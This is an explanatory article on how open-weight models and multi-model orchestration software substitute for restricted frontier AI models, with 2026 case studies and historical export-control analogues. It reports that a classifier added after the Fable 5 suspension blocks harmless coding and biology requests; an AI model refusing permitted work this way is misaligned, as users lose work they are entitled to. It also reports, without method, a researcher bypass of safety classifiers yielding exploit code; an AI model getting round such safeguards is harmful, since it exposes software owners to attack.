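# Open-weight models and orchestration software as substitutes for restricted frontier AI models

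## Frontier models, open-weight models and orchestration software

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Most frontier models come from a handful of companies that sell access to them as an online service. Each company controls the computers that run its models, so the company, or a government with authority over it, can decide who may use them. An access restriction is any such rule or decision that stops some group from using an existing model.

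People who lose access to a frontier model usually still want the work done, so they look for a substitute, meaning another model or system that does the task well enough. Most candidates use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or orchestration software, which divides a task among models and combines their work.

### What model weights are

An AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly small program that calculates with them. During training, a developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights against examples until the outputs are good. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, counts three parts in a model: the architecture (the layout of the calculation), the parameters (chiefly the weights) and the inference code (which runs the calculation on a given input).

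Finding good weights is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, because they are an ordinary computer file.

With a closed model, that file stays on the machines of the developer or a licensed host, and the user sends requests and receives answers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system with a hidden procedure between input and output, which may involve several language models and other processing steps. A customer therefore cannot be sure that a product name refers to the same system as it did last month.

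The provider of a closed model can control its use because every request passes through the provider's computers. According to Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a closed developer can still update safety filters, monitor patterns of use, revoke access or shut the system down after release. Shutdown can be very quick. In June 2026, the US developer Anthropic announced that it was disabling two models for all customers on the day it received a US government order (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

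None of this works on a downloaded copy, because the user runs it on their own or rented computers, where the developer can't see what they do. Sites that host model files, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual users. Anyone who kept a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data of their choice, and this can weaken its safeguards even when they don't intend it to. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they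 are out.

Serving the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, as Tse and colleagues note, so many users pay a hosting company to run one for them. The host can monitor its customers and refuse to serve them. But it doesn't control the weights, so a customer it refuses can use the same model through another host.

### The range from closed to open

AI models can be released with different degrees of openness. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Irene Solaiman proposed a gradient with six tiers. The table below uses the seven tiers from Bengio and colleagues. Its example of a fully open model comes from *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), and its last column is inferred from who holds the weights.

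| Form of release | What outsiders can do | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) | Outsiders never had it |
| Hosted access | Use it through one application or interface | Midjourney v7 | Yes |
| Access through an API | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Also adapt the model, on the provider's machines | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes |
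| Open-weight | Download, run and modify the model | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 (Meta) | No |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study and rerun the training, within licence terms | BLOOM (BigScience) | No |
| Fully open | All of this without use restrictions | OLMo (Ai2) | No |

An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. For access restrictions, the important boundary is between fine-tuning through an API and downloadable weights, because the developer loses control of the model once others can download it. The table sorts releases by what the developer hands over, not by who receives it, so a model offered through an API counts as closed whether it is available to the whole world or to forty approved organisations.

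Most well-known downloadable models are not open source, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make those freedoms practical, it also requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. DeepSeek-R1 was released without its training data, and Meta's Llama models have restrictive licences and lack their training code.

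Missing training data and training code matter less at first to someone who only wants a substitute, because weights and inference code are enough to run a model, and weights are the main thing needed to adapt one. Licences can forbid particular uses, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) doubts that developers can enforce such terms, and cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition. The missing data and code matter more over time, because without them users can keep the model they have but cannot rebuild it from scratch, so they depend on somebody else to publish its successor.

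### Harnesses, routers and workflows

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To fix a bug in a program, it needs other software to supply the files, run the commands it generates and return the results. This software, with its tools, instructions and workflow, is called the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model.

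Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives a stricter test with four conditions:

- a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result;
- tools that let it change something outside itself;
- active selection of what enters the model's limited working context;
- at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates, such as a cap on the number of tool calls.

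Anthropic's Claude Code qualifies as a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. The definition does not tie a harness to one model, and Macedo argues that the better the harness, the less an application depends on a single large, expensive model. If that holds, a user who loses access to a model keeps much of what made it useful. Macedo leaves others to test the conjecture that the engineering advantage will shift from models to harnesses.

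An orchestration layer is software that sends parts of a task to one or more models and combines their work. Suppose an online shop has been charging sales tax twice on discounted orders, and its owner asks a coding tool for a fix. The orchestration layer sends the request and the relevant files to a planning model, which finds that the program calculates tax once when it applies the discount and again at checkout, and proposes deleting the earlier calculation. The layer sends this plan to a writing model, which changes the code. It then sends the plan and the new code to a checking model, which detects that refunds relied on the deleted lines. The layer reports the problem to the writing model, which corrects the code. The owner receives a single fix and may not know that three models, possibly from three companies, worked on it.

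An orchestration layer's worker pool is the set of models it can call. *RouteWeaver* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the ways of using such a pool. In the simplest, a router *R* takes a request *x* and picks one worker, *w* = *R*(*x*), whose answer *w*(*x*) is the output. A router can also work in rounds, sending a sub-question to one model at each step and choosing the next model and sub-question based on all the previous questions and replies.

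The tax example is a multi-model workflow, which Wang and colleagues call agentic routing. For each call the software chooses a model and a sub-question, and it also assigns a role, such as planning or verification, and specifies which earlier outputs the model will see. Some calls can then run in parallel, and one model can check another's work. (Macedo keeps the word "orchestrator" for a pipeline that always runs the same fixed steps. An orchestration layer in the wider sense includes such pipelines and also software that changes course as results come in.)

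Products combine models and orchestration software in various ways. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), another source-code study, found ten coding agents that route work to more than one model. Cline, a harness that runs inside a code editor, lets users choose one model for planning and another for acting. SWE-agent can switch to a different model when an attempt fails.

A 2026 result from GitHub, the software-hosting company, shows why such combinations matter for restrictions. Its coding tool paired Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Anthropic model, with a reviewer from another family, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems from real projects, the pair closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 4.6. A user without Opus could thus have gained most of its advantage over Sonnet. But GitHub gave no score for GPT-5.4 alone,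 so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from combining two models and how much from adding a strong second one. Both models were also closed, so a restriction could have applied to either.

The *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) found that the best model for one role in a worker pool depends on which models fill the others, since a solver works from whatever plan the planner gives it. A team that loses its planning model may therefore also have to choose its other models again.

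### Withholding a model and withholding a capability

The purpose of restricting access to a model is usually to keep a capability, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, from some group of people. The restriction no longer achieves this once the group can get the capability from somewhere else, so whoever imposes it needs to know how soon that will happen.

*Position* (2026), by Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains why this problem is growing. It describes "non-model gains", which are improvements in capability that do not come from a better base model. Inference gains come from using more computation on each answer. Systems gains come from tools, harnesses and multi-model software. Asset gains come from combining a model with something scarce, such as classified data. In one example, researchers had a small open-weight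 model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, generate and combine many attempts, and it performed on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. In another, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Google's generally superior Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

These benchmark results come from 2025 models and do not establish that extra computation can replace a better model on every task. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge limits to this substitution and accept that governing models remains worthwhile. Another objection is that people with access to the restricted model can use the same software with it and pull ahead again. This matters if a government wants to preserve a lead over a rival, but it matters little if the aim is to stop a group from doing a particular thing, because the group could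 still do it, even if others could do it better.

### Lag and delay

The gap between closed and open models is usually expressed as a lag, the number of months between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well on a stated measure. Any lag figure should name its measure. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months on its general capability index between January and May 2026, while its October 2026 estimate for cyber capabilities, listed on its *Open-weight models* page, was six to seven months.

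What a restriction achieves is a delay: the months by which it postpones a given group's use of a capability, counting every route to it. If *t*₀ is the date on which the group would have had the capability without the restriction, and *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the dates on which each remaining route becomes usable, then

delay = min(*t*₁, *t*₂, …) − *t*₀.

The lag between the release of a restricted model and that of an equally capable open-weight model can be much longer than the delay the restriction causes. In a hypothetical case, a company releases a model on 1 January that repairs 80 of 100 test faults in hospital software, but only approved customers can use it. One hospital's software team would have started using it that day but is not approved. The first open-weight model to repair 80 faults by itself comes out on 1 September, eight months later. By 1 April, however, the team has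 connected two weaker open-weight models, one to propose repairs and one to check them, and the pair repairs 80 faults. The restriction therefore delayed the team by three months, and a policymaker who looked only at the lag would overestimate the delay by five months.

The lag can also understate the delay. Suppose the hospital forbids outside services, and the team cannot get computers able to run any of these models until 1 November. The lag is still eight months, but the delay is ten. If the company had never planned to sell to hospitals before March, *t*₀ moves to March and the delay caused by the restriction is two months shorter. The delay can therefore differ for each group that loses access, even though a model has only one lag on a given measure.

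*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a stylised framework from the research organisation RAND, also supports thinking of controls in terms of delay. In this framework, once somebody has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then find the capability worth acquiring, even if policy does not change. Controls that raise the cost of acquisition therefore provide a limited period of delay, which Sytsma would use to build safeguards and defences.

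Judging a restriction therefore takes five steps. The first is to specify who loses access to what, and the second is to predict how those users will respond. The third is to measure how well the substitutes available to them do the task in question. The fourth is to find out what those substitutes depend on, since software that calls a closed model can stop working when that model's provider cuts it off. The fifth is to choose a restriction by weighing the delay it causes against what is given up to get that delay.

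## Specifying the restriction: who loses access to what

A good description of an access restriction lets a reader work out, for any person on any date, whether that person could use the capability in question. It needs five pieces of information:

- the group that the rule-maker wants to stop, such as foreign intelligence services;
- the capability to keep from that group, which is not the same thing as the model that has it;
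- the duration, which may run to a fixed date, until somebody meets a condition, or indefinitely;
- the enforcer, often a different party from the one that made the rule;
- the point of enforcement, meaning the step at which the enforcer checks and refuses, such as when a customer applies or each time a request arrives.

Enforcers can act only on what they can observe. A model's provider can see accounts and requests, but not whether a customer works for a hostile government or is planning a crime. Restrictions therefore rely on a stand-in for the target group, such as a place on a list, a verified job or a nationality. This cuts off anyone who matches the stand-in, including people outside the target group, and misses members of the target group who don't match it.

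### The main kinds of restriction

Developers and governments used five main kinds of restriction in 2025 and 2026. The last two columns of the table are partly inferred from how each rule works.

| Kind | Case | Whom it blocks beyond its target | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to selected partners | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Every legitimate user who is not a partner | Untrustworthy staff inside a partner organisation |
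| Access by verified identity | GPT-5.4-Cyber, April 2026 | People doing honest work who cannot document it | People who pass the check and then misuse the model |
| Exclusion by country or ownership | Anthropic's ownership rule, September 2025 | Ordinary staff of companies with the wrong owner | Hostile users in permitted countries |
| Government order | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | All other customers, including Americans | Anyone content with a model outside the order |
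| Supplier cutting off a competitor | OpenAI and Cursor, announced August 2026 and reversed in December | Developers who use the competitor's product | Users who buy the same models directly |

These kinds of restriction can overlap. For instance, the June order excluded people by nationality, and a government request to OpenAI later that month led to a release to selected partners.

Releasing a model only to selected partners is the simplest restriction to enforce, because the developer refuses everyone else without having to judge who would misuse it. Most of the people this excludes therefore pose no threat. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.1 on general sale but reserved Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

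Verification lets people the developer doesn't already know apply for access. In April 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). After the next model came out, the news site Claw Times described three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and a more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber for those who protect critical infrastructure. An honest applicant who fails the check can still use the standard version and loses only what the higher levels would add.

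Exclusion by country or ownership covers whole populations. Anthropic already refused customers in China and some other countries, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies more than half owned by firms based there, wherever those companies operate. The ban therefore covers an engineer at such a subsidiary in Singapore, whatever they are working on, but does not cover a criminal in a permitted country.

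Suppliers also cut off competitors. In June 2025 Anthropic blocked Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was then planning to buy. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced plans to cut off Cursor, a code editor that SpaceX had bought two weeks earlier. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. It also said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken earlier contracts. OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access on 12 November and immediately withheld future models.

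The shutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. The agreement adds protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. It also makes the GPT-6 family available in the tool, as Reuters confirms in *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026).

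Even after a complete shutoff, developers could have used their own OpenAI accounts inside the editor at standard prices. Under its contract, Cursor could not offer OpenAI's newest models, which appear to have arrived only with the December agreement. The effect on most users was probably small, because OpenAI's models carried only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to the investor Tunguz, who cites Cursor's response. OpenAI's dispute was with SpaceX, but OpenAI acknowledged in its notice that developers who relied on its models would be most affected.

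### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity under Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went on sale to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like dangerous hacking. The public's access to the model's hacking ability therefore depended on how well those safeguards worked.

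Researchers at Amazon found a way around them and got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) describes it as an "is-informed letter", a directive addressed to one company. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that evening and left its other models running.

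Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also said nobody had found a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

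Anthropic later tested the claim about other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If these results are right, the order did not keep the demonstrated capability from anyone, because users could download a model that had it.

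Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and the finding answers only part of the government's worry. A bypass that yields routine results still shows that the safeguards can fail. Anthropic itself described the model behind those safeguards as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the best case for the order, which is that if officials believed a bypass could give foreigners such abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This argument is strongest for a short suspension, since it justifies acting before the facts are known but gives no reason to continue once they are.

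The legal basis was also disputed. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the government's authority plausible but the facts murky. One difficulty is that customers of a hosted service receive answers but never the model itself, so it is unclear what has been exported. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter required a licence for the models and did not mention particular outputs. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at Commerce, later told a congressional committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

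### Why a rule about nationality shut out everyone

The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, even if they reliably showed where people were.

Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality, and it didn't. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, notes that people sign up for a hosted model with little more than an email address and a form that doesn't ask about citizenship. Export controls on goods such as AI chips, by contrast, apply to physical objects that are inventoried and stored in places officials can visit. The order also took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a nationality check.

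Checking the nationality of account holders would still have missed much of the use. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the restriction could also reach internal tools and automated agents that send requests to the models. Suppose a German engineer works for a software company in Ohio, and the company's bug tracker passes her questions to Fable 5 through a single corporate account. Anthropic sees a request from an American customer at an American address. To comply, it would have to refuse her requests and accept her American colleagues' requests, but nothing in the requests would show who sent them.

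The two possible mistakes were also unequal, because serving one foreign national could put Anthropic in breach of a national security order, while refusing an American only lost it business. A company in that position will shut off everyone it cannot classify. On 12 June Anthropic could not classify any of its customers, so it shut off all of them.

Even as written, the directive was poorly matched to its target. The stated concern was a way around the model's safeguards, which would work equally well for a user of any nationality. The rule did not cover American criminals and, as the R Street Institute observes, did not stop Americans from passing the model's answers to foreigners. It did cover citizens of close allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports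 that Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump administration, found it hard to reconcile a ban on British users with the administration's willingness to sell advanced chips to China.

### The terms on which access returned

The directive had no end date, but the White House adviser David Sacks soon wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem so that Fable could return to general release, according to InfoQ (2026).

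The Commerce Department first restored access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to supply the model to a list of US organisations without a licence. The letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, expressly extends the exemption to those organisations' foreign employees. Access therefore depended on a user's organisation, which Anthropic could determine, instead of their nationality, which it could not. The American public still had no access to the safer version.

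Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, as The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, with access through other companies' cloud platforms following later. Anthropic promised:

- earlier government access to test powerful models and their safeguards before release;
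- rapid warnings to officials about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint security research;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked request to the weaker Opus 4.8. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during routine coding. Within days, some users complained of restricted coding tasks and blocked answers to basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a timeline in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

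The settlement replaced a restriction on who could use the models with a restriction on what Fable 5 could do. For 19 days, nobody outside the exempted organisations could use either model. From 1 July, people of any nationality could use Fable 5 again, but without some of its capabilities and with no date for restoring them. The new restriction addresses the stated concern more directly, because a classifier acts on the request itself, regardless of who sent it.

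### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, the government intervened in another release. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

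OpenAI complied on 26 June. About 20 companies received access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that this process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, companies and the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasted this with the order that Anthropic had to obey. But the request came within two weeks of that order, so OpenAI had recently seen what the government could do without a company's agreement.

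The Commerce Department approved a public launch of GPT-5.6 after its AI testing centre ran more tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*. OpenAI released the models broadly on 9 July, as Axios confirmed in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

The limited release lasted 13 days, but the delay the government caused may have been shorter or longer. OpenAI had already expected to stagger the launch, though less severely, so some customers might have waited anyway. It had also been showing the model to officials for a month, and if this held back the launch, the government caused a delay of more than 13 days.

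The restriction was also broader than the concern behind it, which was mainly about hacking ability. It applied to all three sizes of GPT-5.6. OpenAI described the middle size, Terra, as comparable to GPT-5.5 at half the price. Anyone could already use GPT-5.5, so for most purposes people without access to Terra mainly lost the lower price.

### Judging a rule by its text

The people who lose access can differ from those a restriction names, and confusing the two is a common error. Fable went dark inside the United States as well as abroad, but Tunguz writes that it "went dark outside the United States for three weeks", probably because the directive was aimed at foreigners. Cursor kept its OpenAI models, but Tunguz writes that OpenAI cut it off on 12 November, the date OpenAI had proposed. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, a short account from a civil-society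 project, avoids this error by separating what the directive required from what Anthropic did to comply.

This error can distort a judgement in either direction. Someone who assumed that the Cursor shutoff had happened would attribute to OpenAI a restriction that hardly existed. Someone who relied on the text of the June directive would miss its greatest harm, which was to American customers. They would probably also overrate its benefit, because most foreigners had never had access to Mythos 5, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days.

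The remedy is to establish who could actually send a request and get an answer before and after the restriction, and then who had access to the capability, from any model, at each point. For the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, anyone with access to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic never switched off, faced no delay in June. For work that only Fable 5 could do, the delay was up to 19 days for both Americans and foreigners.

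## Predicting the response: why restrictions draw in substitutes

Restricting one product creates customers for its substitutes. How quickly this undermines the restriction depends on what the substitute requires. Users can move to an existing model within minutes, but a country may need many years to replace imported chips.

### Four responses to a restriction

The fastest response is for blocked users to move to the next best model they can reach. This needs no new product, and the user loses only the difference in performance between the two models on the task. After the directive of 12 June 2026, for instance, a company could move its routine programming from Fable 5 to Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. The next best model may be closed, and even from the same developer, so restricting a closed model doesn't necessarily send users to open-weight ones.

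Other suppliers also gain the chance to sell to customers the restricted firm can no longer serve. Those that already have a suitable product can win these customers at little extra cost. Building a new product is worthwhile only if the restriction lasts long enough. Suppose a new model would cost a developer $30 million and earn a profit of $1 million a month from the excluded customers. The developer would need 30 months of sales to break even, so a 19-day suspension would not justify the project. A series of suspensions might, because customers would then expect more of them.

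The suppliers that gain from a restriction may be in third countries. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) models a hypothetical complete break in the chip trade between the United States and China. It was written for ITIF, a think tank that wants chip controls kept to a minimum. In the model, American firms lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. South Korean firms gain $21 billion and European Union firms $15 billion, while firms in mainland China gain only $9 billion. These are estimates for an extreme case, but they illustrate how a control aimed at one rival can strengthen other competitors.

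Users who still have access may start paying for a backup, because a restriction on someone else has shown them they could be next.

Finally, governments fund domestic alternatives. A government may value independence from a foreign supplier enough to support a money-losing project that private investors would reject. Foreign governments also had a warning before the June directive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that a US framework of January 2025 placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, but left the underlying legal authority in place. An allied government could reasonably conclude that Washington might use that authority again.

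### What a backup is worth

The value of a backup can be estimated from the chance of losing the main model and the cost of that loss. Suppose a company believes it has a 10% chance each year of losing access to the model behind its customer service, and that an interruption would cost it $2 million. Its expected loss is

0.10 × $2,000,000 = $200,000 a year,

so it can justify spending up to $200,000 a year on a backup that would prevent the whole loss. If a government then suspends a similar model, and the company raises its estimate to 30%, the limit rises to $600,000. Nothing has happened to the company's own access or to the quality of any model, but it is now willing to pay three times as much.

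This can create demand for a product that nobody wanted before. A backup that costs $350,000 a year is worth buying once the risk exceeds 17.5%, so a rise from 10% to 30% would justify it. If the backup would prevent only three-quarters of the loss, the limit at 30% falls to $450,000, which is still more than the backup costs. A company that could not survive a $2 million loss might pay more than these limits, since they are based only on the average loss and leave out the added harm of going out of business.

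A backup is useful only if it stays available when the main model is cut off. A model from a second American company protects users if the first company withdraws access, but the US government can restrict both, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in June 2026. Nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded open-weight model, so some users may want one as a backup even if a closed model performs better.

There is some evidence that businesses considered this risk. After the June directive, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI customers to work out how to keep operating, though this doesn't show that clients bought anything. Half the respondents to a developer survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used both open and closed models. Some of them may keep an open model as insurance, but others probably use it for cheap, simple tasks and a closed one for difficult work.

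### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, citing privacy concerns, and lifted the ban late that month. The sudden ban let economists measure what happens when a whole country loses a popular AI tool.

The most careful study is *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It compared each user's activity on four working days before the ban with their activity on four working days after it. It then subtracted the change in the other three countries from the change in Italy. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed in all four countries at once, such as the approach of Easter.

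The study found that Italy's ChatGPT ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' output. On an average day, about 23% of users did some productive work on public projects. The estimated effect of the ban on this share was a rise of 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.9 to 2.1), so a relative fall of more than about 4% is unlikely. Italian users became less likely to close issues, which are reported bugs or requests. Less experienced users, however, became more productive, perhaps because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

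*Beyond Code* (2025) instead found that Italian users' productivity fell 8.7% immediately after the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky's choice of measure does not explain the disagreement. They mainly measured whether a user did any work on a given day, which could hide a fall in the amount of work, but they got similar results when they measured amounts.

Even if the ban had no effect on output, that would not show that substitutes worked. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub's OpenAI-powered coding assistant, Copilot, were still accessible. Italians also searched much more for tools that hide a user's location, especially on the first working day after the ban, so some of them probably continued to use ChatGPT itself. Or the ChatGPT of early 2023 may have mattered little to professional programmers. Kreitmeir and Raschky did not observe which tools people used, so they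 can't separate these explanations. The study's four-day window also provides little evidence about the effects of a long ban on a much more capable model.

### Encryption exports in the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Exported web browsers were limited to 40-bit keys, while many banks wanted 128-bit keys. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker trying them one by one would have 2⁸⁸ times as many to try at 128 bits as at 40.

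Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States (*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, 1999). An earlier survey had found 656 products in 29 countries by December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption, and the researchers judged foreign products to be as good as American ones on average.

Several foreign companies advertised their freedom from US rules. One was Brokat, a German company founded in 1994 that sold strong encryption for online banking. According to a US government advisory panel quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, Brokat soon had half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption provided no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the restriction had helped it enter a business much larger than encryption.

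Brokat's software added strong encryption to an American browser that had only the weak export version, so customers could keep the browser they already used. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a similar add-on. Substitutes could appear within a few years partly because the restriction had removed only one component, and the mathematics needed to rebuild it was already public.

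Some American companies also served the market by financing foreign encryption firms, or by buying them and leaving their experts abroad, where export rules were looser. A restricted supplier can therefore provide a substitute itself.

It is much less clear how many of these products existed because of the restriction. The growth of the internet increased demand for encryption everywhere, so the 149 additional foreign products could reflect a growing market instead of American policy. Hoffman and colleagues did not update the count of American products, which was 963 in 1997, but they expected that it had grown too. Americans for Computer Privacy, an advocacy group, paid for part of the research.

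The US Department of Commerce reasonably defended the controls on the grounds that a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption and that the countries developing their own products mostly shared American security interests. A restriction can have a large effect if most people use whatever comes with their software, even when a determined customer can find an alternative. A 1996 US government study, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that US software still dominated world markets, although customers sometimes chose foreign products because they could not judge the strength of the encryption themselves.

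Foreign suppliers remained long after Washington relaxed most of the rules in 2000. Schneier's *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* counted 865 encryption products in 2016, 546 of them from outside the United States. This shows that a foreign industry can last after a restriction is relaxed, but not that the restriction created it.

### Satellites: a control that held

Most of the evidence is against the common claim that US controls on satellite exports were self-defeating. In March 1999 the United States moved commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for exporting weapons. Congress had acted after American companies allegedly helped China find the causes of two failed rocket launches. The rules made it hard to sell American satellites abroad and prevented them from flying on Chinese rockets.

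European companies saw an opportunity, and from 2002 the French company Alcatel Space marketed an "ITAR-free" satellite, supposedly without controlled American parts, which customers could launch from China. According to The Space Review, Alcatel's market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) gave the best-known estimate of the harm to American industry. Its team surveyed 274 companies and business units and received 202 usable answers. Respondents reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, mainly because of slow licensing. The government had refused fewer than 1% of applications, so delay and uncertainty seem to have driven away more customers than refusals did. Some companies claimed that the European Space Agency was funding competing products to avoid the American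 rules. The figures come from companies that wanted looser rules, and they do not show what those companies would have sold without the rules.

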